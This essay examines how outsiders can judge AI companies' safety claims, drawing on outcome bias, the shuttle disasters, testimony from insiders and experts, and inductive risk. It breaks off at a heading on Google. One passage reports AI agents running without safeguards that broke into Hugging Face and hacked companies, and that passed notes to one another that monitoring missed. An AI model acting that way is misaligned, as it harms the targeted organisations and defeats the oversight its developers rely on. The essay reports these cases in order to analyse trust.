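People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when they know the odds that the decision-maker faced. Psychologists call this outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that demonstrated it. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had made the same choice with the same information. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those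 seven had shown the bias too.

The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a classmate who lost had made a better decision than one who won. Students imagined the classmate drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to a deck that was half red and half black. A red card from the first deck was a reason to stay with it, so switching made more sense after a black card. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won both times,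 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey accept that people who don't know what a decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision, and most outsiders are in that position with a company. The bias is giving the outcome extra weight after learning the odds. A parent who knows nothing else about a chatbot can reasonably give its clean record a little weight. If the parent then learns that the company released the chatbot after it failed a safety test, the test is a better guide than the record to whether the release was a good decision.

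### Near misses

Outcome bias is especially harmful when luck has prevented a disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager similarly to the successful one, but gave the manager who failed significantly different ratings. In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

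This wastes good evidence, because near misses are usually much more common than disasters. Suppose the imaginary company reviews its conversations with 1,000 teenagers and finds that the chatbot encouraged 20 of them to hurt themselves, though none of them did. If one teenager in 20 would act on such encouragement, the company should have expected one serious injury. It still had about a 36 percent chance of seeing no injuries, so its clean record is unsurprising even though the product is dangerous.

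But hindsight can exaggerate such warnings. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman points out that when a tank explodes, investigators look for earlier near misses and almost always find some. They seldom check whether the tanks that didn't explode had just as many. If they did, the near misses gave no particular reason to worry about the tank that exploded. A company can avoid this problem by recording near misses as they happen, before anyone knows which will matter.

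### The space shuttle

By January 1986, NASA's space shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a crew. On the next flight, the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

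The 24 safe flights could hardly settle this disagreement. A run without a loss was 79 percent likely if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent likely if the managers were, so it favoured the managers by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. The loss of the next flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the time NASA retired the shuttle fleet in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

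NASA had better evidence than its own short record. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature designs and special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Engineers also disagreed about the chance of failure for the main engines alone, which the manufacturer's engineers put at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's put at 1 in 300.

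Gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights, which was a warning because the design allowed for no erosion. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge's design has failed although it is still standing, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

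NASA also kept part of its record clean by changing what counted as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. After cracks turned up in many of the shuttle's blades, NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He granted that the cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but doubted that anyone knew whether they did. A chatbot company that counted deaths but not hospital admissions would make its record look better in the same way.

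Feynman thought that officials had fooled themselves. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), gives a more sympathetic but more worrying account. Erosion first appeared on the second shuttle flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seal could stand more, and accepted it, which set a precedent for the next decision. When a flight came back with less damage, they believed they had solved the problem. When damage became frequent, they came to expect it. Some engineers wrote worried memos, but NASA was short of money and behind schedule, and it did not stop flying for a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan calls this gradual change in what people accept the *normalization of deviance*. She rejects carelessness and complacency as explanations. Following the rules had made the staff more confident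 that the shuttle was safe, and an outsider looking for reckless people might have found none.

The same thing happened with the foam that insulated the shuttle's fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, reports that foam had come off one part of the tank on 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA treated the resulting damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. A few days later the program's manager held up a similar piece, doubted that foam was the cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it."

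### When a long record is strong evidence

Some safety records are good evidence, and airline passengers have excellent reasons to trust commercial aviation's. One is the number of flights. If an aircraft model has made 10 million flights without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its risk of one is 3 in 10 million per flight, compared with about 12 percent for the shuttle after 24 flights. A fatal crash is also impossible to overlook, and its definition doesn't change from year to year. Airliners make similar trips in similar ways, and manufacturers can't change a design without a regulator's approval. When a design does change, the old record becomes somewhat weaker evidence, as it did for Boeing's 737 MAX.

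Good incident reporting provides evidence that crashes alone cannot. NASA runs a system through which American pilots can report close calls confidentially. Pilots need it because outcome bias can affect their own judgement. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes research in which the bias appeared to distort what pilots learned from close calls. The political scientist Todd La Porte, whose work also appears in the NASA volume, studied organizations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents. He found that they reward people for discovering and reporting errors, without assigning blame, and depend on outside watchers to keep up their standards.

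A product that changes often can still earn a good record if its maker tests every change. Feynman found that the shuttle program did this with its flight software. A separate group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and treated any error as very serious. It had found only about six in all the years of programming. Some managers took this as a reason to cut back the tests. Feynman objected that even a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another, and advised them to save money by making fewer changes instead.

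The imaginary company could make its record stronger evidence in the same way. Suppose it keeps one version of its chatbot in use by 100,000 teenagers and works with families and clinics until it hears about half of the serious injuries the chatbot causes. A version that seriously injured one teenager in 10,000 would then have less than a 1 percent chance of a clean record, so a clean record would raise a reader's confidence that the chatbot is safe from 50 percent to above 99 percent. When the company heard about only one injury in 100, the same record with the same number of users raised that confidence only to 52 percent.

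## What insiders' credentials and knowledge are worth

Parents can't check how many injuries a chatbot company has heard about, but they can often find out who works there. If the head of its safety team has a doctorate and many publications, her word seems worth more than a stranger's. To know how much more, a parent has to judge whether she is an expert on the matter, and philosophers have long doubted that outsiders can do this. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

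In what Goldman calls the novice/expert problem, a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions of their own in the field that could settle the matter. Anyone who read both OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for teenagers and the Youth AI Safety Institute's rating of it faced this problem.

### Partly blind trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that laypeople who rely on an expert do so blindly. In 1991 he more cautiously called such trust "at least partially blind". Suppose a safety researcher says that a chatbot does not raise the risk of self-harm. A parent usually doesn't know what data the researcher used, can't tell how strongly the data support the conclusion, and has never heard the objections a rival would raise. Hardwig thought that laypeople can still gain knowledge from experts, but that they have to take the experts' reasons on trust.

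Goldman replies that people who lack an expert's reasons may still have good reasons to think the expert has some. A juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five sources of similar evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts, their interests, and their track record.

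Novices can learn something from an argument they don't fully understand. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. By this standard, a safety team that explains why a dozen test accounts produced no alert does better than one that only calls the test unrealistic. But Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that well-prepared speakers will outshine real experts who are poor debaters. This objection applies to large companies because they can afford very good speakers.

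Appraisals include degrees, professional licences and jobs. A safety researcher's doctorate comes from a university that probably has no stake in her employer's products. Her promotion to head of safety is weaker evidence, because her employer made that appraisal. Levy points out that people on both sides of long-running disputes usually have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, allied himself with people who spread doubt about climate science.

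An expert's interests are often easier to discover than her competence. Safety staff who own shares in their company gain if a launch goes well, and studies of drug research have linked funding to favourable conclusions. Goldman warns that interests can distort sincere opinions as well as lead to lies, and that outsiders struggle to see a bias shared by a whole field. Levy adds that each side can usually accuse the other of bias. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists need grants, and a novice can't easily judge how much that affects the scientists' conclusions.

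Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Experts who have proved themselves this way can train and certify others, which gives credentials some of their value. A company's safety staff could build such a record by publishing, before each launch, how often they expect the chatbot to miss a user in crisis, and letting outsiders compare the forecast with what happened.

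Even a good record may be evidence of the wrong skill. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces a customer's brake pads, and the customer can tell that the new pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Darby and Karni's patients likewise couldn't tell whether they had needed an operation. Similarly, a safety team may be good at removing the faults users report but not at finding the ones nobody reports.

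Levy concludes from such cases that using Goldman's criteria properly requires much of the expertise that novices lack. He says people do use the criteria, but mainly to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its scientists, and someone who trusts a rival institution will trust the experts there, so both may apply the criteria conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions. He would rather improve the signals that reach the public, much as trade associations and stock exchanges once helped buyers and sellers who could no longer rely on personal reputation.

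Levy's argument is strongest for disputes in which sophisticated people on both sides have had years to prepare. Many company claims have not been disputed for that long, and people can find some useful facts about them without expertise. A parent who doesn't know how to run a study can still find out whether the researcher works for the company and whether anyone outside it has repeated her study.

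### When a second expert adds nothing

A company may say that its whole safety team agrees. Goldman worked out when this kind of agreement is worth more than one person's opinion. Let *H* be the imaginary company's statement that its chatbot does not materially raise the risk of self-harm, *X* the fact that a first expert believes it, and *Y* the fact that a second one does. The probability that both believe a true statement is

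P(*X* and *Y*, if *H*) = P(*X*, if *H*) × P(*Y*, if *X* and *H*)

The same holds for a false statement, with "not *H*" in place of *H*. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the likelihood ratio for their agreement:

[P(*X*, if *H*) ÷ P(*X*, if not *H*)] × [P(*Y*, if *X* and *H*) ÷ P(*Y*, if *X* and not *H*)]

The first bracket is the first expert's own likelihood ratio, and the second is what the second expert's agreement adds. If the second expert is as likely to echo the first when the statement is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. A guru's disciple who repeats everything the guru says is an obvious case. Goldman's result also covers people who agree only 80 or 40 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the statement is true or false.

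In the running example, suppose the first researcher would accept the statement 80 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent if it were false. Her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that the statement is true and raises a reader's confidence from 50 to 67 percent. If a second, equally reliable researcher runs a separate study and also accepts the statement, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. But if the second researcher instead reads the first one's memo, and endorses nine out of ten such memos whether or not they are sound, the endorsement leaves the reader at 67 percent.

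Colleagues at one company usually share data. Suppose that a harmless chatbot always passes the company's only safety study, that a harmful one passes 30 percent of the time by luck, and that everyone on the safety team believes the result. Their agreement that the chatbot is harmless is then 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely if it is harmless as if it is harmful. This raises a reader's probability that it is harmless from 50 percent to 77 percent, whether the team has one member or 50.

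Experts inside a company share an employer and often an outlook. Companies tend to hire people who believe in their work, and those who stop believing in it may leave or keep quiet. The staff who remain can be able and honest and still all make the same mistake. A few experts who work separately can therefore provide stronger evidence than a larger group at one company.

Goldman allows that a second expert who checks the first one's reasons for flaws and finds none, rather than just copying the conclusion, adds evidence even without collecting new data. An internal reviewer can do this if she has the time and authority to reject a study and sometimes does. Levy cautions that all scientists depend on one another, as when a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and that outsiders can't easily tell healthy dependence from groupthink. Outsiders can at least look for agreement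 from people with different data and a different employer.

### When choosing by track record backfires

In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer model to test whether experts can identify the best among themselves when they can see one another's track records. Simulated scientists try to discover how often a biased coin lands heads, and the possible answers are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises their beliefs with some random error, and combines those beliefs with the average opinion of the colleagues who have best predicted earlier tosses. The scientists differ in how much error they make, how much weight they give to their own tosses, and how many colleagues they consult, from the top 5 percent to the top half.

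In Huang's model, every scientist can see every other scientist's complete record, which is much more than outsiders know about a company's staff. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the scientists ended up less accurate, on average, than in a version where they kept the same records but listened to nobody. Being sought after by colleagues also became a much poorer sign of being right.

Early on, some scientists have good records only because they were lucky. The others consult them and adopt their mistakes. Longer records don't fix this, because by then most of the scientists think alike and their predictions are too similar to rank. For example, if a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a scientist who puts the chance at 70 percent will outscore one who puts it at 72 percent by an average of only 0.0004 points per toss, on a scale from 0 to 1.

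Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait until round 51 before consulting anyone, and slightly when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang also discusses a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which trust builds more slowly and the most reliable scientists do come to guide the rest. Real research is far more complicated than tossing coins, and Huang's scientists all gather evidence, which a parent choosing whom to believe does not. Still, the model gives a reason to be wary of reputations that formed quickly. Research on how chatbots affect teenagers is only a few years old, so any reputation in it rests on a short record.

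### Skill at building and skill at judging effects

A leading expert on training language models can know little about why teenagers harm themselves. Training models takes mathematics, programming and a great deal of experiment, and years of it provide almost no practice in the psychiatry and the statistics of rare events needed to understand self-harm.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge questions outside their field. Levy explains that trespassers are usually less reliable than the field's own experts and may not know enough to notice. Ballantyne accepts that skills sometimes transfer. An engineer who has never treated a patient may be the best person to explain why a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, while a psychiatrist may understand the patient but not the software. A claim about chatbots and self-harm needs both kinds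 of expertise, and a parent can check whether the people who made it have both. Experts on acceptable risk are harder to find because philosophers disagree about whether moral expertise exists.

The same gap can affect a company's knowledge of safety. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 of its launches. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay on why he left, he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing a nuclear meltdown or financial collapse. This means that the company's many distinguished researchers were learning to manage serious hazards largely without people who had done it before, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's methods were poor.

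Theranos is a harder case because its board looked highly trustworthy. The American company claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defense secretary William Perry and the general James Mattis. In October 2015 the journalist John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines and that some employees doubted the accuracy of its own. Theranos later voided two years of results from its device, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

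The directors had real credentials, some of them medical. Bill Frist had been a heart surgeon before he entered the Senate, and William Foege had led the Centers for Disease Control. But surgeons order blood tests and epidemiologists use the results, and neither normally has to establish whether a new machine measures potassium correctly. Several directors also knew one another through the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, so each new name added less evidence than it seemed to. Since the directors could not tell whether the device worked, they would probably have joined either way, and their presence on the board was almost no evidence that it did (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

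Some of the people who did know about the problems had hardly any credentials. Tyler Shultz, the director's grandson, and Erika Cheung joined Theranos soon after leaving university and saw its device fail quality checks. Tyler told his grandfather, who believed Holmes instead. Theranos is famous because it failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often eminent boards are wrong. But it does show that a junior employee with access to the results can know more about whether a device works than an eminent director who hasn't seen them.

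### What only insiders can see

The best reason to listen to a company's staff is their access to information. Outsiders mostly test the finished product, while insiders can read the complaints, study conversations that privacy rules keep from everyone else, and see abandoned experiments. When the imaginary company found 20 conversations in which its chatbot encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves, its public record was still clean. Staff who had read those conversations knew more about the danger than a distinguished psychiatrist outside the company.

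Insiders also see models that the public has never used, so they can find problems that customers cannot. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra in October 2026 after it failed the company's own safety tests. Even testing a released model does not necessarily show how a company uses its models internally. In a briefing described in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), two researchers from the think tank GovAI said that AI companies often run their most powerful models with important safeguards off. Both leading companies have acknowledged doing this during tests that went wrong. OpenAI's safeguards were off when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models were running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three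 companies.

An honest insider with relevant training therefore deserves more weight than an equally qualified outsider who has only used the product. Rejecting the insider's report just because she works for the company would waste some of the best evidence there is.

But insiders don't notice everything they could see. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company's monitoring failed to flag this. Alan Chan, one of the GovAI researchers, called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". The staff were much closer to the evidence than anyone else, but for months an outsider could have learned nothing about this danger from their confidence.

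### When insiders disagree

In 2026 several insiders said publicly that their companies were not being careful enough. Resignations began to attract attention in February. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI both left their companies that month. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's advertising plans and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Sharma warned that the world was in peril but did not give a specific reason for leaving.

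Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on the first stage of training models, resigned in September. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself beyond human abilities. He complained that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he did not call the companies' safety work fake.

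The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), was more surprising. He said that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". His statement about the plan deserves more weight than his forecast. He is exceptionally well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and he had no obvious motive to deny that it has one. The forecast is his personal estimate for an event without precedent, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. He was also speaking about future systems, and judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

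Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, thought that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He called OpenAI's culture broken in an interview described by Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). Yet he also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. If he is right, an outsider could have confirmed that the staff were able and well-meaning and still have been wrong to trust the result, because the rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care.

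According to Constantin, OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Outsiders may eventually be able to check some of these measures, but the measures don't show whether Robinson was right about the past, since a company might announce the same improvements either way.

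Criticism from an insider usually counts for more than praise, because the critic has more to lose. But critics need to be counted as carefully as supporters. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) both covered Robinson's essay, as did many other outlets, but all this coverage contains the testimony of one man. Hitzig, Coxon and Robinson objected to different things, so they can't be counted as three witnesses to the same fact.

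In a large company, somebody may resign in protest even if its safety claims are true. Suppose the imaginary company has 500 employees, each with a 1 in 500 chance of resigning publicly over safety within a year if its statement about self-harm is true, and a 1 in 100 chance if it is false. At least one resignation is then 63 percent likely if the statement is true and 99 percent likely if it is false, so learning that somebody has resigned lowers a reader's confidence in the statement only from 50 to 39 percent. Exactly five resignations would lower it to about 2 percent if the five people decided separately. But if four of them left because the first one's letter persuaded them, and the letter would have been just as persuasive had the statement been true, Goldman's result applies to them too, and their resignations add no evidence to the first.

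On these figures, a year without resignations would be strongly reassuring, but only if employees feel free to speak. This is one reason for laws that protect whistleblowers. When contracts or fear of retaliation keep nearly everyone quiet, silence is about as likely if the statement is false as if it is true.

Others besides Hubinger voiced such doubts without resigning. Constantin reports that by early October, staff at several leading AI companies had warned of catastrophic risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed the plan.

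Executives usually have a commercial reason to play down the dangers of what they sell. When they or their employees warn of those dangers, someone deciding whether to trust the next release can reasonably want more evidence than the company's assurance. Employees who speak out may not be typical, though, and a slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead. The warnings are also much less relevant to older models already in use.

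An anonymous survey of all staff would avoid relying on the few who speak up. Suppose 450 of the imaginary company's 500 employees say they believe its statement about self-harm, while most parents doubt it.

The employees may be more confident because they have seen evidence that parents have not, or because people who think well of chatbots are more likely to apply for jobs at a chatbot company. The total of 450 doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The survey would be more informative if it also asked employees whether they had read the chatbot's conversations with teenagers. If those who had were much less confident than their colleagues in sales, a parent should give more weight to the readers' view, even though they are the smaller group.

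## Whether a company can vouch for its own ethics

Staff who have read a chatbot's conversations with teenagers are well placed to judge how much harm it does, but not necessarily how much harm is acceptable. Suppose everyone agrees that a new version of the chatbot raises serious self-harm cases among 100,000 teenagers from 10 to 12, as in the invented figures used earlier, and that it improves the school marks of 30,000 others. To decide whether to keep the new version, somebody has to weigh better marks for many teenagers against serious injuries to two, and judge whether it matters that the two never agreed to the risk and that the company profits from it.

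### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. If he is right, a company can't have its scientists establish the facts and leave all the value judgements to somebody else. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want to be very sure before they accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept a batch of belt buckles on weaker evidence. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

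A little algebra shows how the required confidence depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the imaginary company's chatbot is harmful, *H* the cost of releasing a harmful chatbot and *B* the cost of holding back a harmless one. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

which is the same as

(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* > *H* ÷ *B*

The left side is the odds that the chatbot is harmless. If releasing a harmful chatbot is four times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the odds must be better than 4 to 1, or more than 80 percent confidence. If it is 99 times as bad, the company needs more than 99 percent confidence. A company and a parent who are both 90 percent confident can therefore disagree about the release without either being wrong about the facts. They may disagree because the company counts lawsuits and lost sales in *H*, while the parent counts the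 injuries themselves.

Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave it to others to accept or reject the hypothesis. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent is accepting another hypothesis, and must decide that the evidence for that one is good enough too. Some philosophers still find this reply unconvincing. Isaac Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and held that only decisions about action require weighing practical consequences. His distinction doesn't help a company much, because releasing a product is an action. But Jeffrey's objection suggests that it is useful for a company to publish its estimate and the uncertainty around it, since this leaves more of the judgement to readers than declaring the product safe.

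### Values in the data

Even a published estimate may depend on earlier value judgements. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives an example from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical reported on rats that had received dioxin for two years, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Other pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. The three examinations produced different counts of livers with tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify some slides, so they voted and treated four votes as a consensus.

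A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless risks understating the danger of dioxin, which could harm the public, while classing them all as cancer risks overstating it, which could impose needless costs on industry. Scientists often avoid bias by hiding which animals received which dose, but that didn't fully work here because the livers at the higher doses, where most of the doubtful growths were, also showed signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognize. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules. The count doesn't prove that the paper industry's pathologists were biased, since the profession had changed its categories for rat livers in the meantime.

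Companies that review chatbot conversations face similar choices. If a teenager writes "I can't do this any more", a reviewer has to decide whether they mean an exam or their life. Suppose the imaginary company finds 20 replies that clearly encourage self-harm and another 60 that might. It could honestly report 20 or 80, depending on which mistake it considers worse. Publishing both numbers would let parents see how much the count depends on that choice.

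Not every scientific judgement is like this. Douglas accepts that the consequences of error hardly matter if the chance of error is tiny, and that wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it. But more careful statistics can't always remove the problem. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can resolve some of the trade-offs in research.

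### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Many philosophers find it odd to take a moral view on someone's word, so parents may not be able to accept a company's moral judgement as they would a doctor's diagnosis. The philosopher Sarah McGrath gave an example in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. It seems sensible for a driver to turn left on his wife's word because she has a better sense of direction. But it seems strange for a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat to believe it is immoral because his wife told him so, even if she is usually right.

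Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". A company that announces that its product's benefits outweigh its risks, without explaining why, is offering something close to this. Hills thinks people should aim at moral *understanding*, which includes being able to explain in their own words why something is right and to work out the answer in similar cases. They usually can't get this just by being told the answer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a simpler explanation of why deferring to others on moral questions seems odd, which is that the person deferred to is no better placed to judge. Once a company has told parents what it knows about the risks, they may be as able as its managers to decide what risk is acceptable for their child.

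However, some philosophers defend moral testimony. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that people often take moral advice and are right to do so. In one example, a couple's families have both offered to help pay for their wedding, and the couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer family for more, because their own interest in the money may bias them. A friend may also have more practice at judging fairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, which sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert.

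Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that moral experts exist. People who face a difficult moral decision often take time to gather facts, look for their own biases and talk to others, because they expect to judge better afterwards. Moral philosophers spend much longer on such questions, know the existing arguments and have colleagues who criticize their conclusions. Lohmar infers that their moral judgements are more reliable than the average person's.

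A company's ethics team could have the same advantages if the company gives it enough time and lets outsiders criticize its work. It might then judge some questions better than a parent who has thought about them for ten minutes. But the couple in Sliwa's example ask a friend because they stand to gain from one answer, and a company that will profit from a launch is in the same position. By her reasoning, the company should seek moral advice from people with less at stake.

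### What would count as a good moral record

Even if some companies have good moral judgement, parents need a way to tell which ones. McGrath compares moral experts with weather apps. Anyone can check an app's forecast of rain by going outside, but people can check a moral judgement only against their own moral views. People with mistaken views will therefore tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes. Academic credentials don't solve the problem, because well-qualified moral philosophers disagree about many things.

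McGrath suggests that if you have often disagreed with someone and later come round to their view, you have some reason to think they are right the next time you disagree. Pierson asked whether utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, have earned this sort of trust. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on the treatment of animals, and John Stuart Mill on the rights of women. McGrath agreed that this counts in their favour, but said that a fair assessment would also compare their record with those of rival schools.

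A company could try to build a record of good ethical judgement. Suppose it refuses to let its chatbot act as a teenager's romantic partner, although its rivals allow this and most customers see no harm in it. If most people agree with the refusal five years later, that is some evidence of good judgement. One case is weak evidence, because a company that decided by tossing a coin would be right half the time. It would be right on all of five separate questions only once in 32 attempts. The company would also need to publish every important decision, with its reasons, at the time, so that it could not pick out its successes later.

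Such a record would still be weaker evidence than a forecaster's. People may come to approve of a practice because they have got used to it, and a company with a billion users can help that happen. Agreement from the people who bore the risk would be more convincing than agreement from satisfied customers.

### Meaning well

People who know the staff of an AI company sometimes vouch for their good intentions. Kant's example of two shopkeepers, which Hills discusses, shows why motives and actions should be assessed separately. Both shopkeepers give their customers the right change, but one acts out of duty and the other out of self-interest, so people can do the right thing without a good motive. People with good motives can also do the wrong thing.

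Good intentions are still evidence of effort and honesty, because employees who care about users will probably look harder for harms and be less willing to hide what they find. But good intentions are much weaker evidence that the company has struck the right balance between those who profit and those who bear the risk. Suppose that well-meaning people run 90 percent of the companies that get this balance right and 80 percent of those that get it wrong. The likelihood ratio is only 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1, so a reader who was 50 percent confident that a company had the balance right should become 53 percent confident after learning that well-meaning people run it.

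One reason to expect a ratio this low is that staff hear much more from people who benefit from the product than from people it harms. They read messages from grateful users and work with colleagues whose jobs depend on the product, but they may never meet a family it has harmed. Even kind and conscientious staff may therefore give too much weight to the benefits without noticing.

McGrath notes that when many otherwise good people do something wrong, their doing it looks like evidence that it is acceptable. A new employee may see that thoughtful colleagues are comfortable with a launch and conclude that it must be fine. But those colleagues may only be echoing one another, like the guru and disciple in Goldman's example.

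It would also be a mistake to reject a moral view because the people who hold it don't live up to it. Doctors who smoke still know about medicine. Similarly, a company that abandons one of its principles shows that its statements of principle are a poor guide to what it will do, but not that the principle was wrong. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept its word without being moral experts.

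### Google's principles and its ethics council

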